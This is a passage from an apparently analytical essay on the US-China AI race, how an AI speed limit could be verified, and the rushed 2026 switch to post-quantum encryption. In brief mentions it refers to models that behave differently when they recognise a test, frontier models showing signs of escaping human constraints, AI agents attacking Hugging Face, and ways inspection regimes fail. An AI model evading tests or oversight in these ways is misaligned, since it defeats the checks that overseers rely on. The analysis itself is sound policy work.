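| 2026 | Overall performance of the best models, in Stanford's AI Index | China 2.7% behind |
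| 2026 | Frontier models, in an industry estimate | China "100 days" behind |
| Summer 2026 | Complete working attacks by China's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 12% and 14% |

A 2.7% gap in performance cannot be converted into days, and it may be small partly because the tests no longer separate the best models well. Estimates in months are easier to use, but they usually start from the day a company announces a model. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so its real lead over GLM 5.3 was nearer five and a half months than four. Adler points out that the lead could also be shorter than it appears, since a Chinese company may have a model it has not announced.

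Lin's estimate was about resources as well as models. Chinese executives at the same Beijing conference said that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times as large as theirs, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM, warned that the gap might be widening. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) suggested that the executives were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful American chips, which may have given them a reason to sound gloomy.

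The difference in computing power matters more as AI takes over AI research, because a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers. So two countries could have nearly equal public models and still progress at very different speeds. The available figures support the threat claim that Chinese developers are only months behind, but whether they could take the lead is much less certain.

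### Whether China wants the same thing

The threat claim is also about China's aims. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". As a contrary sign, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

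Much of China's visible effort has gone into using AI widely. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a year in which China narrowed the gap, worked on a rival body for governing AI and backed open-source models. Technology executives and investors in Shen's article say China is ahead of the United States in getting AI applications to ordinary users. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) reports that speakers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July promoted AI agents as a driver of productivity, while smaller sessions discussed how to provide the "security" that President Xi Jinping wants alongside prosperity.

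These priorities are only partly reassuring. A company that wants to sell capable agents will try to make them better at programming and research, abilities that could also speed up AI development or help a hacker. China could therefore acquire dangerous AI without deciding to race for superintelligence. But a government that mainly wants economic growth may be easier to persuade to limit the most dangerous work than one that wants world domination.

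*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a different objection to Amodei's reasoning. It argues that an authoritarian government's oppression of its own people doesn't prove that it threatens other countries, so the useful question is how aggressive it is. This is a fair correction, but a government that has been cautious abroad might become bolder with an overwhelming advantage, and its successors might have other plans.

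### Would China carry on alone?

In January Amodei assumed that China would keep developing AI no matter what the democracies did. That would be most damaging if Chinese developers could also keep up their present speed without American help. If they are 100 days behind and American companies stop improving their models for a year, they would catch up in about 100 days and be ahead for the rest of the year.

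| Chinese speed during the American halt | Position after a year |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | China about 265 days ahead |
| Half | China about 83 days ahead |
| A quarter | United States about 9 days ahead |

Short delays are much less risky than a year's halt. If every American company adopted Anthropic's six-week delay and Chinese developers did not slow down at all, the United States would still be 58 days ahead. The case against a year's halt is strong unless China would also slow down a great deal.

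There is reason to expect an American halt to slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they benefit from knowing which American methods work. OpenAI's o1 used a new approach to reasoning, and DeepSeek roughly matched its results within months. Some developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei calls for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". A company that relied entirely on copying could catch up during an American halt but not get ahead. Chinese companies also do original work, though, and nobody knows how much slower it would be without American models to learn from.

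Chinese AI companies also depend on American technology for chips. Executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said US export controls were hindering their research. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese industry is adapting to the chip shortage through its choice of hardware, open models and data. The claim that China's speed doesn't depend on what America does is therefore partly false, because American decisions about chips and model access already affect that speed. That doesn't mean China would slow down out of goodwill.

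### How Beijing answered the slowdown proposal

Beijing's first response to the September proposal was hostile. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry treated one executive's blog post as American policy, but the post had also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Technology commentator Xiang Ligang observed that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

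Chinese commentators were already suspicious. After Anthropic called in June for AI laboratories to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before. In Qi's article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no company will really slow down, because "They all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, says Americans expect other countries to treat them as Americans would treat others.

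Johnson cited China as a reason not to slow down, and Chinese commentators cited Johnson as proof that American talk of slowing was insincere. This exchange is close to Jervis's spiral. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might carry on.

The Chinese position became more specific on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that would hold AI back because of "one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post's reporting. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, with strict safety rules like those in civil aviation.

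However, Gao accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Those are close to the systems that worry Amodei, so the two men may disagree more about whether to slow down before dangerous AI exists than about which AI is dangerous. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, pointed out that, under Gao's approach, developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

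China's official statements also show more concern about safety than its reply to Amodei suggests. On 3 November its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

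None of this commits China to slowing down. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and secretly built more of them. But Soviet leaders expected those weapons to give them an advantage they could control, and a ruling party that insists on control has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. The Qiushi essay suggests that people close to the Chinese leadership have this fear.

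### What a lead would buy

Cutting corners to build an AI system first gains little if rivals soon catch up. Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous abilities, says that once one company builds a system, a handful of others can often do the same within months. A senator said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". Adler replies that building American ones would not stop Chinese ones from following soon after.

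Supporters of racing can answer that a lead of a few months may matter far more in future. If AI made research ten times as fast, a 100-day lead would equal 1,000 days of progress at today's speed. The leader might then gain a decisive advantage before anyone could copy its work. This is the best reason to doubt that followers will keep catching up as they have in the past. It is also a reason for caution, because faster research would leave people much less time to notice that a system was going wrong.

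The current lead is also too short for the safety work its supporters have in mind. If China did not slow down, one of the 60-to-90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would use up most of a 100-day lead, and he wants an extra year or two for safety research. His January essay dealt with this by adding chip controls rather than by skipping tests. The controls would hold China back for a few years and give the democracies a "buffer" to "spend" on building AI carefully.

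Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use a lead to make AI safer, even if it had one. Aschenbrenner's plan required a government that cared about an international safety regime, and they find little sign that the Trump administration is worried about losing control of AI. The plan also required the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to persuade or force Beijing to accept American terms. Aschenbrenner did not clearly explain how this would work.

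Dropping safety rules may not gain much time. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, because companies know what the law expects of them. Much of the research he relies on concerns pollution controls, whose effect on competitiveness has generally been small. That research may be a reasonable guide to the effects of requiring AI companies to publish test results, but it is a poor guide to the effects of requiring them to stop a training run.

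### If nobody can control the winner

Racing could harm the United States even if it won. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind could start a war, and that the winner might lose control of its own system. An American system that escaped human control would be no safer for Americans than a Chinese one.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, although such AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Amodei rejects theoretical arguments that disaster is inevitable or even probable, but still regards it as a real risk. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this with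 the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Supporters reply that if someone will build such a system anyway, the more careful side should build it first. Under the break-even condition, this justifies hurrying only if the winner remains much safer than its rival after dropping precautions. Adler reports that Anthropic found DeepSeek's early 2025 model had almost no safeguards against questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was a competitor with an incentive to say so, but the result is some evidence that American and Chinese companies differ in how well they prevent misuse. There is less evidence that they differ in how well they prevent loss of control, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were American.

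Many supporters are more afraid of a Chinese victory in which the AI does as it is told. The Chinese government might then benefit while everyone else lost their freedom, so the hazard would not be shared. Someone who considers this nearly as bad as losing control of AI can reasonably accept more risk to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator at home. Amodei partly agrees. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might abuse powerful AI, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies, including his own.

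Racing could lead to war even if AI never became superintelligent. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might attack data centres or risk a nuclear crisis. Rendall and colleagues think that politicians' scepticism about superintelligence makes this less likely for now. They worry more about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory.

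### Chip controls and protection against theft

The United States can slow China down without skipping any tests of its own. Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them the "single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and thinks export controls mostly work. Complaints from Chinese executives support this view. He expects the benefit to last only a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

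Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This weakens the case for rushing AI development, because China needs such hardware to catch up. Officials who believed that every month of the lead was vital would have good reason to block these sales before asking American companies to drop safety tests.

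Chip controls also make diplomacy harder, since the Chinese government cites them as proof that American talk of safety is really about containing China. They may make China more determined to build its own industry, though Amodei says it was already determined to do so.

Better security has fewer drawbacks. A rival that steals a finished model gets the benefit of years of work at once, and Aschenbrenner himself warned that American laboratories were protecting their secrets badly. Anthropic's six-week delay helped to protect the lead. Faisal reports that the company used it partly to better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues.

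Security cannot stop a rival from learning what a public product does, or from having the same idea independently. Limits on suspicious bulk use can make distillation harder, but ordinary customers also send models many questions. Copying is even harder to stop once a developer publishes a model's weights. Even so, Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants the same mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

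The two countries could also cooperate on narrower problems. Amodei is sceptical of most international agreements on AI but sees some hope for one on biological weapons, because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Rendall and colleagues suggest joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if talks on a speed limit failed. If it worked, whoever finished first would be more likely to know how to control the AI they had built. But joint research could leak useful knowledge to a competitor, so its organisers would have to separate methods for controlling AI from methods for improving it.

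### What inspectors could check

A speed limit would need a way for each side to verify that the other is keeping to it. Training a frontier model currently takes a great many specialised chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity, all of which inspectors can look for.

| What to check | How | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Record each chip from the factory to the data centre, then count them on site | Smuggled chips, chips sold before the register began, and factories closed to inspectors |
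| Data centres | Find large sites from satellite images and power use, then visit them | Work split among many small sites |
| Training runs | Examine records and repeat parts of the calculation | Unregistered chips and falsified records |
| Finished models | Test them for dangerous abilities | Models that nobody declares, or that behave differently when they recognise a test |

During the missile-gap debate, satellite images showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. They could provide some similar evidence about AI. But a missile site has only one purpose, whereas a data centre may be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing.

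In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the model's developer would keep records of how it was trained. Inspectors would check a random sample of snapshots against those records. If a forbidden run left 100 snapshots and inspectors examined 5% of all snapshots, they would have less than a 1% chance of missing all 100. This works only if the chips are on the register and their owner has not tampered with them.

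Checking for recursive self-improvement would be harder. A company can use the same chips and the same model to write a customer's software or to design its next AI system. To tell which it is doing, inspectors might have to read the company's research, which companies and governments would resist. In the 1990s, the United States and Russia failed to agree on access to each other's biological laboratories for similar reasons.

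Better algorithms would gradually undermine any limit based on chips. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years and would be far easier to hide. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Verification could therefore allow more time for safety research, but probably could not enforce a permanent ban.

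Verification also has to work quickly, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests. If China broke an agreement and inspectors noticed after 30 days, the United States would have lost less than a third of a 100-day lead. If they noticed after a year, the United States could be well behind. The American lead, which officials cite as a reason to refuse a limit, would also give the United States some protection if it accepted one and China cheated.

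China would have less to gain from a limit that kept it in second place. Washington could make such a limit more attractive by relaxing chip controls in return for inspections, but that would shrink the lead that protects the United States if China cheats. Before a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for 24 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put the risk of an AI catastrophe at the top of the agenda, but its title warned against relying on the two leaders to slow development.

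## What evidence should decide whether to drop a precaution

People who disagree about whether a reckless adversary leaves time for caution differ partly over values and partly over checkable facts. For each of the five claims, the table lists the evidence for and against it, and people who could supply that evidence but would gain little from the answer.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Who could supply it |
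|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attacks, tests or deployments that outsiders can count | A thorough search that finds nothing | Inspectors, or analysts whose employer will not get the money |
| Independence | The adversary pressed on when the careful side held back before | It slowed down or sped up when the careful side did | Historians and regional specialists who can read the adversary's own records |
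| Speed | Similar shortcuts that delivered sooner | Time saved early and lost later to repairs | Government auditors |
| Cost | Few failures among products that skipped the test | Serious faults that the test caught in the past | Accident investigators |
| Alternatives | A fair trial of the safer measure that failed | Somebody who already uses it successfully | Engineers with nothing to sell |

An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence against a threat if the search was likely to find it. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that an enemy has a secret weapons plant, and inspectors find nothing. If the inspectors would find such a plant 80% of the time, officials should lower their estimate to about 17%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

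The independence claim, that adversaries will act the same whatever the careful side does, is the hardest to test because nobody can see how they would have responded to a choice the careful side didn't make. Sometimes the careful side can test it with a short, announced pause. If rivals ease off too, the claim is weaker than it looked, and if they race ahead, the careful side has lost only a few weeks.

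Most people with the relevant knowledge have some stake in the decision. The companies that count software attacks also sell protection against them, and a testing office has its own reasons to value tests. It helps if analysts are paid the same whatever they find, and if somebody with the opposite interest can examine their data.

### How accurate threat forecasts are

The best evidence that intelligence analysts can forecast well is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from those that would not, and they were well calibrated, meaning that events they considered 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. Their main error was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and on those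 that mattered more for policy.

The study covers one small unit, which Barnes had managed himself, and only forecasts whose outcomes later became clear. Claims about a secret weapons programme are harder to score because the truth may stay hidden for decades. An earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found much poorer forecasting among 284 political experts, who on average did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

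An accurate forecast can also be exaggerated by the time a politician repeats it. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann studied the American case for invading Iraq and listed four signs of threat inflation. Officials make claims that disinterested experts find implausible, assume the worst about several unrelated facts, accept weak evidence of danger while demanding strong evidence of safety, or use circular reasoning. The third is especially useful because an outsider can spot a double standard without knowing what the enemy has.

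Kaufmann chose a case in which the threat was already known to be false, so his work cannot show how often governments exaggerate. Randall Schweller, another political scientist, studied states that respond too weakly to real dangers, as Britain and France did in the 1930s.

### Team B and the use of rival analysts

If analysts share a bias, a government can ask other people to look at the same evidence. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three outside panels do this. One studied Soviet air defences and another studied missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and is the panel usually called Team B. The organisers deliberately picked members who were more pessimistic about Soviet intentions than the CIA was.

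Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had wrongly assumed they thought like Americans. Its criticism of the CIA was fair, and the agency had recently underestimated the number of Soviet missiles. But Team B's own predictions were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the actual number was about 235, according to the arms control specialist Anne Hessing Cahn. It also suggested that the Soviet Union might already have a system in service for detecting submarines without using sound, though it had found no sign of one.

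A Senate committee reviewed the Team B exercise in 1978. It accepted some of Team B's criticisms but thought the choice of members had settled the result in advance. That flaw in the design doesn't show that rival analysts are useless. A fairer test would have included a panel that suspected the CIA of exaggerating the Soviet threat, and required every panel to give forecasts with numbers and dates, to be scored later.

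### Why the historical record misleads

Successful shortcuts of every kind tend to go unnoticed because nobody sees the attacks they prevented, whereas failed ones lead to official inquiries. But precautions have the same problem, since nobody sees the crash that a flight test prevented. A shortcut that worked only by luck may also look like proof that the precaution it skipped was unnecessary.

When little goes wrong after a precaution is taken, it is hard to tell whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computer systems because many programs could not handle the new year, and very little went wrong. Defenders of the effort said it had worked. Sceptics pointed out that countries that had spent much less also had few problems. That comparison is better evidence than the lack of problems alone,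 although the countries that spent less may have depended less on computers or used repairs that others had paid for.

Secrecy hides evidence of both accidents and foiled attacks. The Soviet Union concealed the cause of the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, and intelligence agencies seldom describe the attacks they stop. Some of this evidence can be recovered. Decoy computers record attacks that would have hit real ones, and since 1976 a NASA system has let American pilots report near misses confidentially.

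### Who should have to prove what

Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is in these disputes.

The case for presuming caution is strongest when the harm would be irreversible. A government that keeps a precaution today can still drop it next month, but it can't recall an escaped virus. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against "serious or irreversible damage". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of this precautionary principle forbid everything, because there are often serious risks both in acting and in not acting. A general who wants a weapon quickly can also argue that losing a war is irreversible.

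The case for favouring speed by default is strongest when attacks are already under way, because the threat is then beyond dispute and people can count the harm from each day's delay. This was true when roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq. In that situation, anyone who wants another month of testing should explain which faults it is likely to find.

The law of self-defence has a stricter standard for acting before an attack. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such an act required a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". That standard would be far too strict for software patches, but it is about right for a step that could kill many people and that nobody could reverse.

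The burden of proof can also be divided according to who has the information. People who want the shortcut usually know most about the adversary, so they should have to establish the threat and independence claims, in private to someone with a security clearance if necessary. People who run the tests know what the tests have caught and how long they take, so they should have to show that the tests are worth the delay.

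### Rules for making the decision

Anyone proposing a shortcut should name the precaution they want to drop, because a general call to "cut red tape" is too vague to evaluate. If the proposal is to skip the two-week compatibility test on particular servers, engineers can look up what the test found last year.

An organisation should write down its conditions for dropping a precaution before it comes under pressure to do so, because conditions set in advance are harder to bend to suit what someone already wants to do. OpenAI's clause about careless competitors does this reasonably well, since it requires the company to confirm what a competitor has done.

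An exemption should also have an expiry date, and renewing it should require new evidence, because an expiry date alone achieves little. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 lapses each year unless the president renews it, and it was still in force more than 45 years later.

It is often better to investigate before dropping a precaution. If a shortcut has an even chance of gaining 10 units of benefit or losing 8, taking it now is worth 1 unit on average. If a month's investigation would reveal the outcome in advance, waiting and then taking the shortcut only if it will succeed is worth 5 units on average, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay loses more than 4 units. The Corona satellites provided this kind of information, and cost far less than an arms race against missiles that did not exist.

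The answer changes if the decision is easy to reverse. If a failed shortcut could be undone after a month with a loss of only 1, taking it now would be worth 4.5, and waiting would be better only if the delay caused a loss of less than 0.5. Both presumptions rest on this arithmetic, because information is more valuable when harm is irreversible, and waiting for it does more damage during an attack.

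People who did not make the decision should review it afterwards. They need a record of what the decision-makers believed at the time, preferably with probabilities, because people whose forecasts fail tend to remember having been less certain than they were. The review should also cover decisions to keep a precaution, since a committee that examines only the precautions it dropped can't find out how much was lost by keeping the others.

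### The switch to new encryption in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. These future machines could solve the mathematical problems that protect most internet traffic today. The NSA was responding to private reports from AI companies of weaknesses in encryption already in use, rather than to the threat from quantum computers. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, American agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

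Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a second statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies now plan to finish switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. A presidential order from June gives government agencies much longer, until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the whole switch.

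Planning and testing normally come before such a change, and they are the precaution at risk. An earlier deadline does not require anyone to skip them, although a tight enough one might.

#### Why stolen data can be read later

When two computers connect, they usually use a mathematical method to agree on a secret key, then scramble their messages with it. An eavesdropper who can't read the exchange can still record it. If somebody later finds a practical way to defeat the method, the eavesdropper can work out the old key and read the recording. Switching to better encryption protects only messages sent afterwards. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

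The benefit of switching early depends on how long the information has to stay secret. Suppose the old encryption becomes readable at the end of 2034. Medical records that must stay private for ten years are exposed if anyone sends them under the old system now. Switching at the end of 2030 exposes about four more years of such records, while switching by mid-2027 exposes about seven more months. For messages that must stay secret for only three years, both dates are early enough.

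Skipping a two-week test would protect only two more weeks of records, while moving the deadline earlier would protect another three and a half years' worth. The need for speed is therefore a strong reason to switch early but a weak reason to skip the test. The case for skipping the test would be stronger if attackers could already break the encryption, because they might then be able to impersonate websites or forge software updates as well as read old messages.

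#### What the public cannot yet know

Anthropic, OpenAI and the American and British governments have not named the weakened algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the algorithms the NSA told operators to look for that the problem probably lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much web traffic. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already excluded those curves. Both recommend moving faster anyway. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Bruce Schneier has since written that a reliable source told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people, and neither the companies nor the governments have confirmed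 his account.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British learned of it from their American partner through classified channels, so the confirmation is only partly independent. The NCSC has kept its own target of 1 January 2031 for the most urgent work, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*.

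Outsiders do not know how much computing power an attack would need, or whether anyone else has found one. A complete attack that runs in a few hours is easy to verify, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, because its discoverers can hand over the code and let others try it. Experts usually need to examine a method that only somewhat reduces the computing power an attack needs.

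Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency both breaks codes and advises on them, so it has a stake in what the public learns. NIST, the government's civilian standards body, has less of a stake but has said very little. Outside cryptographers reviewed separate Anthropic research before its publication on 30 November, and a similar group could examine the secret findings.

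#### What a rushed switch could break

Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K repairs without the years of planning, and warns that a rushed change will cost far more and could take down important systems. Older equipment may not support the new algorithms. The digital signatures that prove a website or an update is genuine are harder to replace than the method for agreeing on keys. Valsorda points out that new signatures protect a system only once it no longer accepts any of the old, vulnerable ones, and removing those too early can cut off devices that support nothing else.

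The new algorithms may also have weaknesses. In July Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was not yet protecting any real systems (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The research published on 30 November included a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Three companion papers supported the security of that family of methods. The new standards still look much safer than the old algorithms, but organisations should make sure they can change algorithms again.

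#### The five claims applied

| Claim | State of the evidence on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threat | Strong that weaknesses exist and that spies collect encrypted data; no public evidence that an adversary can exploit the weaknesses |
| Independence | Strong, because spies will keep recording whatever defenders do |
| Speed | Strong for secrets that must last many years, weak for skipping short tests |
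| Cost | Unknown for most organisations until they test the change on their own systems |
| Alternatives | Good ones exist for most systems |

The best alternative to an untested switch is a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so an attacker must defeat both. Hybrids are already widely available for agreeing on keys, and Valsorda notes that the NSA dropped its usual resistance to them. Systems that can't change yet can use larger versions of established algorithms for a while. An organisation could therefore start now with the secrets it must keep longest, roll the change out in stages, and leave the most fragile equipment until last.

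It could also decide in advance what would count as an emergency. If NIST or an independent group confirmed a practical attack on a named algorithm, it would be reasonable to shorten tests to hours on exposed systems that use the algorithm, and to disconnect any that could not switch algorithms in time. Without such confirmation, the evidence supports setting an earlier deadline but not skipping tests.

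#### The pause in code-breaking research

The same discoveries have prompted a second use of the argument. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. One source complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would carry on, because "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI's statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for a similar view.

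The claim that others would find the attack independently is plausible here, since mathematicians outside the United States don't need American permission to look for it. The announcement may even have encouraged them by revealing that there is something to find. But the 90-day estimate is about AI models in general, so it is poor evidence about code-breaking. The pause also has a sensible purpose, because a leaked attack would help criminals long before everyone had switched to encryption that resists it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to make such decisions.

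Restricted research is safer than either a complete halt or open publication. A small group could keep looking for weaknesses, report them to the people who must fix them, and publish once most systems had changed. The NSA is considering similar rules, including security clearances and a first look at important findings. But if clearances exclude the many foreign cryptographers who work for American companies, the remaining group may miss weaknesses that others find. The NSA could set a date for the pause to end unless independent cryptographers with access to the findings agree that it is still needed.
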